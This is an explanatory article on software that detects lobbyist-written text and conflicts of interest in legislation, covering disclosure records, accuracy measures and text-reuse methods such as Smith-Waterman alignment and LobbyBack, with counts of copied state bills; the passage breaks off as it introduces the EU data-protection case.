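# Automated detection of lobbying influence and conflicts of interest in legislation

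## What counts as lobbying influence or a conflict of interest, and what records show it?

Automated detection of lobbying influence uses software to search public records for signs that an outside group shaped a law, or that a legislator had a private stake in it. Some tools compare bills with texts published by interest groups. Others analyze the reports that lobbyists file, or link donations, gifts and shareholdings to votes. Reporters, academics and anti-corruption groups have built many of them. All the tools can work only with what somebody wrote down and made available, and a good deal of lobbying happens in conversation.

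In a typical American state legislature, a member decides to sponsor a bill, and lawyers in the legislature's drafting office write it in statutory language. After the member introduces the bill, a committee hears witnesses and may amend the text, then both chambers vote and the governor signs or vetoes it. In the European Union, the executive, called the European Commission, proposes nearly all laws, and the European Parliament and the Council (where national governments sit) amend them, so a lobbyist in Brussels often offers wording for an amendment rather than a whole bill.

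Legislators have practical reasons to accept text from outside. Many state legislators work part-time with at most one or two aides. Together, the state legislatures consider roughly 70,000 bills a year, according to Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, which describes a text-matching tool from 2015. Drafting also takes care, because a new definition has to fit every other section that uses the word. A group that supplies a finished draft saves the legislator a lot of work.

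A model bill is a template law that a company, trade group, campaign or other body writes for legislators to introduce. The best-known American supplier is the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), and the State Innovation Exchange does similar work for liberals. Legislators also copy from one another. In StateScoop's *Researchers develop new program for tracking influence in state bills*, Bob Lannon, a software developer at the transparency non-profit Sunlight Foundation, described reusing old bills as "a known tool of the trade", not plagiarism.

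Lobbying has no single definition, as the European Court of Auditors noted in an audit of the EU's lobbying register, but the definitions in use generally describe an organised effort to get a particular result from public officials. Their differences affect which activities are recorded. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* covers any activity that aims to influence EU policy or legislation, including drafting amendments and writing position papers (documents in which an interest group says what it wants from a law). The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 is narrower, defining a lobbyist as a paid person who contacts officials more than once for a client and, over three months, spends at least 20% of their time working for that client on lobbying. Someone who only writes a model bill and posts it online does not meet that test because they have not contacted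 any officials.

States have their own rules, and the same argument goes on there. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, reported that Wisconsin legislator Chris Taylor wanted ALEC and similar groups to register as lobbyists. It also quoted an Arizona campaigner against ALEC's school voucher bills who didn't object to sponsors introducing the bills and only wanted them to cite their source. Most lobbying and most borrowing of text are legal.

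A conflict of interest can exist without any lobbying. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines it as a clash between an official's public duty and private interests that could improperly influence how the official does the job. The conflict is actual if the clash exists now, potential if it could arise in a future role or decision, and perceived if a reasonable observer could see one even where none exists. An official can therefore have a conflict without having done anything improper. The OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026) describes conflicts of interest as "not corruption per se", and the OECD recommendation behind these definitions rejects a simple ban on private interests as the goal. Legislators own houses and have pensions, so a sensible policy gets them to declare such interests and step aside when necessary.

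### From a matching text to an accusation

In a hypothetical case, Representative Marsh sponsors a bill to cut the time tenants have to sue over mould from four years to one. A program matches 180 words of the bill to a model bill on the Landlords' League website. A careless reader could draw four conclusions from this match: that the texts are similar, that the League wrote the bill, that the League changed the law, and that Marsh did something wrong.

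Showing that two texts are similar requires the least evidence. It takes only the texts themselves and a person to check that the shared words are not boilerplate, such as a definition of "tenant" that every housing bill in the state repeats.

To show that the League wrote the words, an investigator needs dates and, ideally, a paper trail, because the League may have copied its model from another state's statute or from an earlier bill of Marsh's. In a real case from Data Science for Social Good, the closest match for a 2015 Wisconsin bill banning most abortions past the 19th week of pregnancy was a 2012 Louisiana bill, almost word for word. The match alone did not show who wrote either bill. According to StateScoop, it took an ordinary web search to trace some of the language to an advocacy group.

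The best evidence of who wrote a bill is usually its drafting file, which contains the emails, notes and earlier versions from before a member introduced it. Wisconsin opens these files to the public. One from 2014 showed that business groups had helped draft a bill making it harder to sue asbestos manufacturers. Another, from 2015, showed aides to Governor Scott Walker asking for a rewrite of the state university's mission statement, which undercut Walker's claim that the change was a mistake. But the Center for Public Integrity reported that more than half of the states keep such files confidential. In those states, outsiders often can't prove who wrote a bill, even when they can show that it resembles another text.

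The League changed the law only if the law would have been different without it. Marsh may have campaigned for a shorter time limit for ten years and used the League's text just to save a week's drafting. Useful evidence would have to come from outside the matching passage, and would include Marsh's earlier statements, successive versions of the bill, accounts from members who changed their votes, and the record of similar states where the League was not active.

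*Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) used software to compare lobbies' position papers with the speeches and amendments of members of the European Parliament (MEPs). It defined a link between a lobby and an MEP as "a convergence of views" on some issue. Influence might explain the convergence, but so might a lobby's habit of seeking out MEPs who already agree with it. The researchers published results only for groups of lobbies and parties, because a spurious link could damage a named MEP's reputation.

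Misconduct requires breaking a rule. Suppose Marsh owns six rental flats. Marsh then has a conflict of interest on this bill, but it isn't misconduct if Marsh declared the flats and the chamber lets landlords vote on housing law. It is misconduct if Marsh left the flats off a compulsory declaration or sponsored the bill in return for money. Marsh would have the same conflict even if the bill used none of the League's text. Even a close match with that text therefore doesn't by itself show misconduct.

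### What the records contain and leave out

Bill texts and amendments are the easiest records to get in bulk. They name a sponsor, but usually not the person who wrote the text. A text-matching tool also needs interest groups' own documents to compare them with, and collections of these are much less complete. Data Science for Social Good had more than 500,000 state bills to search but only 2,400 model bills, from a small number of groups, and could not match any that a group had kept private. Suresh and colleagues downloaded 766,437 PDF files from the websites of 4,230 European lobbies. After they removed documents that were not in English or that their classifier did not recognise as position papers, 48,970 documents from 2,558 lobbies remained.

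The main American source on lobbying itself is the lobbying report, which the 1995 Act requires federal lobbyists to file quarterly. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), the report must list the issues lobbied on, including any bill numbers, the chambers of Congress and federal agencies contacted, and the lobbyists' names. A bill number alone is not enough, since a client may care about only one paragraph of a very long bill. But the form has no field for which members of Congress a lobbyist met or whether the client supported or opposed the bill, so two companies on opposite sides can file reports that look the same.

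Lobbying disclosures omit some small operations and occasional lobbyists. A lobbying firm need not register for a client who pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends $16,000 or less. A chief executive who flies to Washington to press an official is not named if they stay under the 20% threshold, although a registered company must include the cost of the trip in its reported spending. Filers also round amounts to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earns $5,700 reports $10,000.

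Filers also make mistakes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits lobbying disclosures each year for Congress. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimated that 22% of quarterly reports may have failed to properly disclose a lobbyist's past government job. By checking a sample against the Federal Election Commission's database, it also estimated that 7% of lobbyists' separate contribution reports omitted at least one donation. For most other items, most lobbyists could provide documents to support what they had filed. The law does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered but did not, or to establish whether the reports cover all lobbying, so no error rate exists for either.

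Joining the EU Transparency Register is formally voluntary, but the EU institutions require it for some activities. An unregistered lobbyist cannot meet a commissioner, hold an access pass to the Parliament or speak at one of its hearings, as Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), who manage the register, explain in *Transparency in European Public Affairs*. MEPs are the large exception, because the rules only recommend that they limit themselves to registered lobbyists. They must publish their scheduled meetings, but not unplanned phone calls and emails, which the European Court of Auditors pointed out do not count as meetings. The register also mostly excludes political parties, churches and public authorities.

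The register's financial figures can't be added up to a total because different types of registrant report different things. Companies and trade associations disclose what they spend on lobbying, consultancies disclose revenue from each client, and non-commercial bodies disclose their whole budget and its sources. Registrants choose their own category. In data from October 2022, the European Court of Auditors found that about a third of registered NGOs (1,207 of 3,529) had not disclosed their funding because they had declared that they represented only their own or their members' interests.

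The amount of European data has grown very fast. By April 2026 the register held 17,269 organisations, 4,112 of which had joined in 2025, and MEPs had logged 63,518 meetings in under two years, according to *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026), published by the campaign group Transparency International EU. The two sets of records are hard to join because only slightly more than half of MEPs log a meeting under the organisation's official register name. Transparency International EU, for example, appears as "Transparency EU" and "TI Europe". Even when the name is right, the description can be useless. The Good Lobby's *Who is the new EU Parliament meeting* found many that read only "exchange of views".

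Campaign finance filings have the same trouble with names. California campaigns report the donor, date and amount of each donation, but donors have no standard identification number. CalMatters' *Data Sources & Methodology*, which documents the non-profit newsroom's database of the state legislature, gives the example of a "Bob Smith" who testified in 2023 and another who testified in 2024, who may or may not be the same person. Deciding whether two records refer to the same person or organisation is called entity resolution, and CalMatters warns that its database will always be imprecise without an identification system. Staff also sort donors by hand into 438 types of business, which requires judgement about whether, for example, Tesla is a car company or a technology company. Donation records also don't show whether a donor hoped to influence a vote or simply liked the candidate.

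Gift and asset declarations come closest to showing conflicts of interest. California legislators file a form each year listing their stock, property and business interests, along with gifts and trips that others paid for. A legislator may accept no more than $10 a month from a registered lobbyist and $590 a year from any other single source, but job-related travel has no limit. There is also no limit on payments that a legislator asks someone to make to a third party, such as a charity, but the legislator must report them once they pass $5,000 from one source in a year. Because the main form is annual, a January gift can go undisclosed for a year or more.

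Nearly every country in the OECD survey requires members of parliament to declare their interests, but fewer than half publish the declarations. Only 21% of countries had verified at least 60% of the declarations filed over the latest two years. A program that uses unverified declarations will repeat any errors officials made in them.

Votes and hearing transcripts show what legislators did and said in public. A vote doesn't record a legislator's reasons, and a bill that a committee chair never schedules produces no vote to analyse. Transcripts include what witnesses said at a hearing but not private conversations outside it. California's legislature must post video of its hearings within 24 hours, but CalMatters, which transcribes the video with software, still spends at least two hours of human editing on each hour of video. California also records which organisations registered support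 for or opposition to a bill, which the federal lobbying report does not.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Most of these tools score each bill, or each pair of a lobby and a legislator, and flag a match when the score is above a threshold. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 bills, and careful readers check them all and find that 100 contain text from a model bill. The counts below are invented.

| | Contains model text | Does not | Total |
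|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags it | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Tool does not flag it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the tool flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. It differs from the share of flags that are wrong, which is 45 of 125, or 36%. The base rate is the share of true cases among everything the tool examines, here 10%. The lower the base rate, the larger the share of flags that will be false.

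Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more true cases. A stricter setting might flag 60 of 100 true cases and 9 innocent ones, raising precision to 87% and lowering recall to 60%. Data Science for Social Good found decent matches only at scores above 100, and advised users worried about missing bills to check lower scores too.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a tool's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One version of the software that Suresh and colleagues built had an AUC of 0.76. At the threshold they chose, which was strict enough for practical use, it flagged 32.5% of the true pairs and 5% of the others. The AUC alone does not show that the tool missed about two thirds of the true pairs at that threshold.

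All of these measures require correct answers to compare against, and even a modest question can be hard to settle. When two of the researchers separately sorted 200 documents into position papers and everything else, their agreement was 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they had to talk through the differences. They had no correct answers for influence itself, so they used proxy labels, which are observable stand-ins for the truth, and counted a pair as true if the lobby or the MEP had retweeted the other. The 0.76 therefore measures how well the software predicts retweets. A lobby may retweet an MEP it has never influenced, or write an amendment without retweeting anyone.

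## How does software find text in a bill that an outside group wrote?

The systems that researchers and journalists have built for American bills mostly look for text reuse, which means the same or nearly the same wording in two documents. A reader given Representative Marsh's bill and the Landlords' League's model bill could find the shared passage in a few minutes. Knowing which documents to compare is harder, because tens of thousands of bills appear each year and any of them might borrow from any of thousands of model bills. Software has to search those pairs quickly and still recognise a passage after someone has edited it.

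### Scoring a passage word by word

The Legislative Influence Detector came out of a 2015 summer fellowship at the University of Chicago. Data Science for Social Good's *Tracing Policy Ideas From Lobbyists Through State Legislatures* describes it as essentially a plagiarism detector for state bills. It uses local alignment, a method that finds the best-matching passages in two documents, allowing for some changed, added or missing words. The detector compares words using the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 for comparing genetic sequences.

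Data Science for Social Good's scoring rules add 2 points for each matching word and subtract 1 for each mismatched word or gap. A gap is a word in one text with no counterpart in the other.

Suppose the League's model contains the sentence "A tenant shall file any claim for mould within one year", and Marsh's bill has "A tenant must file any claim for mildew within one year". Each sentence has eleven words, and they differ in two.

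| League's model | Marsh's bill | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | +2 | 2 |
| tenant | tenant | +2 | 4 |
| shall | must | −1 | 3 |
| file | file | +2 | 5 |
| any | any | +2 | 7 |
| claim | claim | +2 | 9 |
| for | for | +2 | 11 |
| mould | mildew | −1 | 10 |
| within | within | +2 | 12 |
| one | one | +2 | 14 |
| year | year | +2 | 16 |

Nine matches earn 18 points and two mismatches cost 2, which leaves 16.

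A person can see which word belongs beside which. Software has to work that out, and it gets harder when one text has an extra word. Smith-Waterman does it with a grid. One text runs down the side and the other across the top, and each cell holds the best score of any match that ends at that pair of words. The software fills a cell with the largest of four numbers:

- the score diagonally up and to the left, plus 2 if the two words match or minus 1 if they don't
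- the score directly above, minus 1
- the score directly to the left, minus 1
- zero

Anything beyond the edge of the grid counts as zero. If Marsh's bill had "claim for black mould" where the League's model has "claim for mould", the grid would look like this:

| | claim | for | mould |
|---|---|---|---|
| **claim** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **for** | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| **black** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **mould** | 0 | 2 | 5 |

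The highest number, 5, marks the end of the best match. To find the beginning, the software retraces the steps that produced the 5, moving diagonally to the 3, up to the 4 (which skips "black"), diagonally to the 2, and off the edge. That path has three matching words, which add 6 points, and one gap, which subtracts 1. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) includes a proof that this procedure always finds the highest-scoring passage under any scoring rules the user picks.

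The zero in the list of four numbers makes the alignment local. It keeps the score from falling below zero over pages of unrelated text at the start of a bill, so that text doesn't lower the score of a copied passage further on.

Fifty matching words score exactly 100, so an unedited passage needs at least 51 words to pass the suggested cutoff, and an edited one needs more. Six sentences in a row edited as heavily as the mould sentences would score 96 and seven would score 112, so a passage with that much editing would need about 77 words. A match can continue across a longer insertion. If Marsh copied 50 words, added 30 new ones and copied 50 more, the whole stretch would score 100 − 30 + 100, or 170.

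The values 2 and −1 are choices, and a score of 100 means something different under other values. Linder and three co-authors report that the detector's developers later tested scoring rules on 13,530 pairs drawn from 165 bills, which experts had labelled for text reuse. The best results came from 3 points for a match, −2 for a mismatch and −3 for a gap. Under those rules, the two mould sentences score 23, and 34 matching words are enough to pass 100. Teaching slides from the project, Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector*, use another set of values.

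Linder and colleagues also penalized the first word of a gap more than each word after it. Because someone who edits a bill tends to insert several words at once, the researchers reasoned that whether an insertion occurred should count for more than its length.

Whatever the settings, the score measures only wording. The sentence "A tenant shall not file any claim for mould within one year" reverses the League's rule, but under the original settings it scores 21 against the League's version (eleven matches and one gap), higher than Marsh's faithful paraphrase. The detector also treats near matches as mismatches. In the Wisconsin abortion bill, it counted "16" in one text and "sixteen" in the other as a mismatch, and did the same with a misspelling of "neurodevelopmental". The published data include the matching text from both documents and its position in each, so a reader can check the words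 behind a score.

### Searching before aligning

Filling in the grid is slow because the number of cells is the product of the two documents' word counts. The small grid above has 12 cells. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, 2016) reports that state bills average 1,205 words, so a grid for two average bills has about 1.45 million cells. A collection of 500,000 bills contains roughly 125 billion pairs. Data Science for Social Good estimated that aligning everything could take thousands of years.

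The detector therefore first uses a search engine, Elasticsearch, to pick the 100 documents most similar to the one being examined, and runs the alignment only on those. For half a million bills, this reduces the number of comparisons from 125 billion to at most 50 million. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016), a conference paper on the system, reports that it cut the time needed to find a case of text reuse from days to seconds.

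The search engine indexes words and short strings, such as "federal land manager", and gives the most weight to strings that are frequent in one document and rare in the rest. A string like "the provisions of this section" gets little weight because it appears in so many bills. Linder and colleagues ran a version that took the 25 most distinctive five-word strings from a bill and looked for other bills that contained them.

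One simple method is to rank bills by how many words they share with the outside group's text. Many plagiarism detectors do roughly this, using a "bag of words" that records how often each word appears in a document and ignores the order. "I kicked the ball" and "the ball I kicked" therefore have identical counts. A common way to compare two sets of counts is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the words appear in the same proportions and 0 when the documents have no words in common.

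The counts describe whole documents, so they can miss a short copied passage. Suppose a lobbyist writes one page of a 900-page bill, and each page has 300 words. The lobbyist wrote only 300 of the bill's 270,000 words, and removing them would hardly change the counts. Comparing the counts with those for the lobbyist's model bill therefore reveals almost nothing. Local alignment would still give the 300 copied words a score of 600, no matter what surrounds them.

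But the detector's first step also ranks whole documents, so it could miss the borrowed page before the alignment begins. If someone searches with the 900-page bill, its most distinctive strings may all come from the other 899 pages, and the model bill may not make the top 100. Searching with the model bill should work better, since every string then comes from the text that might have been copied. Linder and colleagues used 500 candidates and checked whether that was enough by trying 1,000. The number of bills with even modest scores always stayed below 500. This suggests that 500 candidates are enough for typical bills, which run to a few pages, but it doesn't show that 500 are enough for very long bills or that a list of 100 would be enough.

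They also tested how much alignment improves on word counts. They took 1,000 bills from tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by policy, and compared how well each method identified which of about 490,000 pairs came from the same table. They scored the methods by the area under the precision-recall curve. When true cases are rare, guessing scores much lower on this measure than on the AUC. Guessing scored 0.06, cosine similarity 0.15 and alignment 0.17. The gain over cosine similarity is small, but the test may well understate it, because two bills can be in the same table without sharing a sentence, and word counts are good at recognising a common topic.

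A more persistent problem is boilerplate. The opening formula "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly" has nine words and scores 18 under the detector's original rules, more than the mould sentences, although it has nothing to do with the content of a bill. Linder and colleagues reduce the score of any passage whose vocabulary is ordinary for legislation. They compare its words with those of 1,000 randomly chosen matched passages and calculate:

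adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to the 1,000 passages)

A passage with a raw score of 100 and an average similarity of 0.4 would drop to 60. An earlier study of Congress instead had people label passages as boilerplate or substance, then trained software on the labels. That method costs more, and it allows only one label for passages that are partly both.

### Counting shared strings and sentences

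For a 2019 investigation of model bills, *USA TODAY* and *The Arizona Republic* used a different method, which the Center for Public Integrity describes. A dozen statehouse reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills by searching interest groups' websites, reading old news coverage and interviewing lobbyists and lawmakers. The newspapers then compared the models with nearly a million bills, most of them from 2010 to October 2018, which made about two billion possible pairs.

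Two filters shortened the list. A bill and a model had to share at least one subject keyword, such as "guns" or "abortion" (some bills had 30 or 40 keywords), and a string of at least six words in the same order. Before looking for strings, the software reduced each word to its stem, so that "walks", "walked" and "walking" all became "walk". Changing "file any claim" to "filing any claims" would therefore not affect the match, though it would lower the score under the Legislative Influence Detector's rules.

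A pair that passed both filters received a score out of 100, based on three things:

- the length of the longest string that the bill and the model shared
- the number of shared strings of five or more words
- the number of shared strings of ten or more words

The newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or higher, which meant a substantial amount of the text was the same. They chose this threshold to be cautious, and accepted that it would exclude many bills that probably borrowed less.

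The two mould sentences would not pass the second filter by themselves, because their longest shared string, "file any claim for", is only four words. A bill needs just one shared six-word string anywhere in its text to get a score, and wholesale copying produces many. Local alignment can follow a passage through a changed word, which would end the string in the newspapers' system. But the newspapers' score depends on the number and length of shared strings, so it shouldn't fall much if a drafter moves whole sections around. Moving sections breaks up a local alignment, which needs the words in the same order.

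Joe Walsh, who worked on the Legislative Influence Detector, reviewed the newspapers' system and praised its scores, which use a 100-point scale, as "nice and round" and "easy to show and explain". A Smith-Waterman score is harder to interpret because it has no upper limit and grows with the length of the match. Linder and colleagues found scores as high as 21,000. The published explanation of the newspapers' system does not give the weights of its three factors, however, so an outsider cannot recalculate a bill's score.

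The system was expensive. Even with both filters, it kept the equivalent of more than 150 computers running without a break for months.

The search can take little computing when the question is narrower. In a much smaller project, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility looked for bills on artificial intelligence that resembled any of three model bills: one from ALEC, one from a civil rights organisation called the Lawyers' Committee, and one reportedly from the software company Workday. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compared these with 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, a total of only 5,412 pairs.

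Their software splits each document into sentences and ignores any with fewer than ten words. It then compares each remaining sentence in the model with the text of the bill, using the partial fuzzy ratio. This measure counts the characters that someone would have to delete or insert to turn one text into the other. Turning the League's mould sentence into Marsh's takes six deletions and six insertions, and the two sentences together have 110 characters, including spaces. The similarity is therefore 1 − 12/110, or about 89%. "Partial" means that the software looks for the best-matching stretch of the longer text, so a model sentence still counts if a drafter has put it inside a longer one.

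A sentence counts as reused if its similarity reaches 80%, and a bill counts as "highly similar" to a model if it reuses at least ten of the model's sentences. The mould sentence would count as reused under this rule. Because the comparison works on characters, a misspelling lowers the similarity very little, whereas the Legislative Influence Detector would count the whole word as a mismatch. But small changes that matter a great deal also have little effect on the score. For example, adding "not" after "shall" leaves the similarity above 90%.

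Pham and colleagues set the threshold for high similarity at ten shared sentences after looking at how many sentences each bill shared with the three model bills. They wanted one threshold that suited all three. A fixed number is easy to apply, but it makes the test depend on the length of the model bill. A bill that copied every sentence of a nine-sentence model bill would not count as highly similar.

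They also shortened the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words. From each they kept the first 1,000 characters, plus 1,000 characters before and 2,000 after every mention of a keyword such as "facial recognition". On average, this kept 23% of the words in these bills. This is a sensible way to find one page about AI in a 900-page bill, but a borrowed passage that never mentions AI would be cut before the comparison began.

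Comparing documents sentence by sentence also shows what a legislator left out. Pham and colleagues plotted the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 against the Lawyers' Committee model, with one document's sentences along each axis and a dark mark for every close match. The marks form a nearly unbroken diagonal line, as they would for two copies of the same document, with a gap where the model has a title on data security that the bill omits.

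A match between a bill and a model text does not show which influenced the other. The Workday model became public only in March 2024, but some of the bills that resemble it date from 2023. Pham and colleagues could not tell whether legislators had received the model privately or some of the bills had influenced the model.

### Learning from labelled examples

The methods described so far follow hand-written rules and work only when the borrowed wording is mostly unchanged. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin (2015), in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, tried to detect bills that borrowed an idea from a model bill as well as those that borrowed its wording. They digitised nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from ALEC, along with the state bills introduced or enacted between 1995 and 2013.

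One method uses a supervised classifier, software that learns from labeled examples. Researchers read a set of bills and label the ones that borrow from a model bill, which is a template written by an outside group. The software looks for patterns that distinguish those bills from the rest, then uses them to sort bills the researchers haven't read. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's version works in two stages and separates bills that share specific language with a model bill from those that share only its underlying concepts.

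The bills of most interest are those that share only concepts with a model bill. Burgess and colleagues note that Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin found legislatures that had rewritten a model bill almost completely while keeping its ideas. Such a bill would have a low Smith-Waterman score. But a shared concept is weaker evidence of borrowing than a shared paragraph, since two people who want to shorten the time limit for mould claims may write similar bills independently.

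A classifier's accuracy also depends on its labels. People have to read the bills and decide what counts as borrowing a concept, which takes time, and they make mistakes and disagree. The examples came from ALEC's proposals, so anyone looking for a trade union's or an environmental group's influence would probably need to label a new set. Later systems that match texts by meaning can avoid some of this work.

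### Reconstructing a model bill that nobody has published

The methods described so far need a copy of the model bill, and many groups keep theirs private. LobbyBack, which Burgess, Giraudy and Adar built at about the same time as the Legislative Influence Detector, uses only the bills themselves. If six states introduce nearly identical bills, the shared text probably came from a common source, and the six versions contain clues to its wording. Burgess and colleagues compare this to biblical scholars' attempts to reconstruct "Q", a lost source, from later texts.

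LobbyBack first sorts bills into clusters. It indexes strings of four to eight words from more than 550,000 state bills, and for each bill it searches for others that contain at least half of its 100 most distinctive strings. It then links bills that share enough text into a network, which another program divides into tightly linked clusters. Legislators often reintroduce a failed bill the next year, so LobbyBack keeps only the earliest bill from each state to avoid counting repeated attempts separately.

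LobbyBack splits every bill in a cluster into sentences and groups the ones that seem to be versions of each other. Many text tools discard very common words at this point, but LobbyBack keeps them because "shall" and "may" mean different things in a statute. It sets aside sentences that resemble nothing else in the cluster, which removes most of what individual states wrote themselves.

Finally it lines up all the versions of each sentence, starting with the two closest and adding the others one at a time. At each position it keeps the word that more than half of the versions share. If no word has a majority, it lists the alternatives. Suppose five states have a version of the mould sentence. Three use "shall" and two use "must", and the deadlines are 60, 90, 90, 120 and 180 days. LobbyBack would produce something like:

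A tenant shall file any claim for mould within {60, 90, 120, 180} days

The list in braces also shows which details the states changed, and so perhaps which ones they argued about.

Burgess and colleagues collected the text of 1,846 model bills and tested whether LobbyBack could rebuild them from state bills alone. They found a matching cluster for 360. They then kept the 122 model bills for which more than half of the sentences had a close counterpart in the state bills, since no method can recover a sentence that nobody copied. On those 122, LobbyBack's average F1 score was 0.6. F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, and is low if either is low.

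This is a decent result on favourable cases. The test excluded model bills that legislators had used only in part, and partial use may be more common. The test also used a word-count comparison to decide which reconstructed sentences were close enough to the originals to count as correct, so nobody checked that they had the same legal meaning.

LobbyBack reconstructs sentences more accurately when it has more copies to work from. Burgess and colleagues counted the word changes needed to turn a reconstructed sentence into the true one, and the average was 24.4 for clusters of two or more bills and 17.2 for clusters of eight or more. A simpler method, which picks the most typical sentence from each group, averaged 25.4 and 19.4. LobbyBack's advantage over this method is therefore fairly small, apart from its list of alternatives. It also does not put the reconstructed sentences in their original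 order.

The larger difficulty is that a cluster of similar bills may not involve a lobbyist. States also produce near-identical bills when a new federal law requires them to update their own, or when they copy a neighbour. "Stand Your Ground" laws, which allow people to use deadly force in self-defence, are an example. University of Michigan School of Information's *Lobbyists' model legislation unmasked* (2016) attributes their similar language to ALEC, which wrote a model and lobbied states to pass it. But Burgess and colleagues point out that ALEC based its model on Florida's law. A reconstruction from the later bills might resemble ALEC's model and Florida's statute about equally.

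### The five systems compared

The resources each system needs depend mostly on how many pairs of documents it compares and how much human preparation it requires. A newsroom that already has one suspicious model bill could use an ordinary computer to do what the ACLU and Brown did. Searching all fifty states for unknown model bills requires a system more like LobbyBack, followed by a lot of reading.

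| System | What it needs | What it can match | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative Influence Detector | Model bills or other bills to compare | Passages in the same order, with some words changed, added or missing | Seconds for each bill, after the work of building a search index |
| *USA TODAY*/*Arizona Republic* | Model bills, and subject keywords for every document | Unbroken strings of words, ignoring differences in word endings | More than 150 virtual machines for months, plus a dozen reporters to collect models |
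| ACLU and Brown University | A few model bills and a set of bills on one topic | Sentences of ten or more words with small edits, in any order | Little computing, with 1,804 bills and three models |
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | Model bills, and examples that people have labelled | Shared language or shared concepts | Mainly the time of the people who label the examples |
| LobbyBack | A large collection of bills, but no model bill | Sentences that bills from several states have in common | A search for every bill in the collection, then alignment within each cluster, then research to find a source |

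## How many copied bills have been found, and how reliable are the counts?

The two largest counts of copied bills in American states each came to about 10,000, or roughly 1% of the bills searched. The similarity is mostly a coincidence, because the two teams covered different years, used different lists of model bills and defined copying differently.

| Count | Bills searched | Model bills | Result |
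|---|---|---|---|
| *USA TODAY*/*Arizona Republic* | Nearly 1 million state bills, mostly 2010 to 2018 | More than 2,100, from many groups | At least 10,000 near-copies, of which more than 2,100 became law |
| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | All state bills, 1995 to 2013 | Nearly 1,000, all from ALEC | 10,370 bills introduced and 1,573 enacted |
| Legislative Influence Detector | More than 500,000 state bills | 2,400, from a small number of groups | 14,137 matches with model bills |
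| Pham and colleagues | 1,804 state and federal bills on AI, January 2023 to mid-April 2025 | 3 | 25 matches |

### State bills

The newspapers counted the 10,000 bills that scored 80 or higher on their 100-point scale. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an estimated 10,000 more scored below 80 but had probably taken some of their text from a model bill. A looser threshold would therefore have roughly doubled the published figure.

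In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin also counted bills that share only the underlying concepts of an ALEC proposal, which the newspapers' software would have missed. However, their total covers only ALEC.

They also report that bills derived from ALEC made up 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of all bills enacted. These shares allow a rough check on whether ALEC's bills passed unusually often. If 10,370 bills are 0.8% of the total, the states considered about 1.3 million bills. If 1,573 laws are 0.7%, about 225,000 became law. So about 17% of all bills passed, compared with 15% of those derived from ALEC. Because the published shares are rounded, the rate for all bills could be anywhere from 15% to 20%, so there is no sign that ALEC's bills passed more often than other bills.

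The share of bills that are copied also depends on how many bills the states consider. The Center for Public Integrity estimates about 100,000 a year and Data Science for Social Good about 70,000, while *The Legislative Influence Detector* gives a figure of at least 45,000.

The detector's 14,137 matches are instances of text reuse, not separate bills, so a bill that resembles three model bills can add three to the total. It also found 45,405 matches between bills from different states. These state-to-state matches show how text travels between legislatures but don't identify an outside author.

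Repeated attempts to pass the same text increase every count of copied bills. Data Science for Social Good followed one bill that began in South Carolina in 2010. The states it lists for each year add up to 42 introductions and eight passages by 2015. A count of copied bills would include all 42, although they may come from a single document.

A smaller search in Arizona gives a better idea of what such totals include. Wyloge, Jarvis and Price, reporters at the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting, ran the state's 1,361 bills from 2016 through the Legislative Influence Detector, then asked sponsors and lobbyists about some of the matches. A Republican's bill for a balanced-budget amendment to the US Constitution used text from ALEC's website. A Democrat's employment bill combined provisions from Minnesota, a food workers' union and a federal bill by Senator Elizabeth Warren, and its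 sponsor also credited the State Innovation Exchange. A third bill, which barred state contractors from boycotting Israel, was almost identical to one from Illinois, but a former lawmaker who supported it said no national group was formally promoting it.

### Amendments to the EU's data protection law

The best-known European count covers a single law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which limits what organisations may do with personal data. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, and companies and trade associations sent MEPs their preferred amendments, sometimes in documents of more than a hundred pages. Some MEPs who disliked this campaign leaked examples, and in 2013 the website LobbyPlag compared the lobbyists' texts with the amendments MEPs had proposed.

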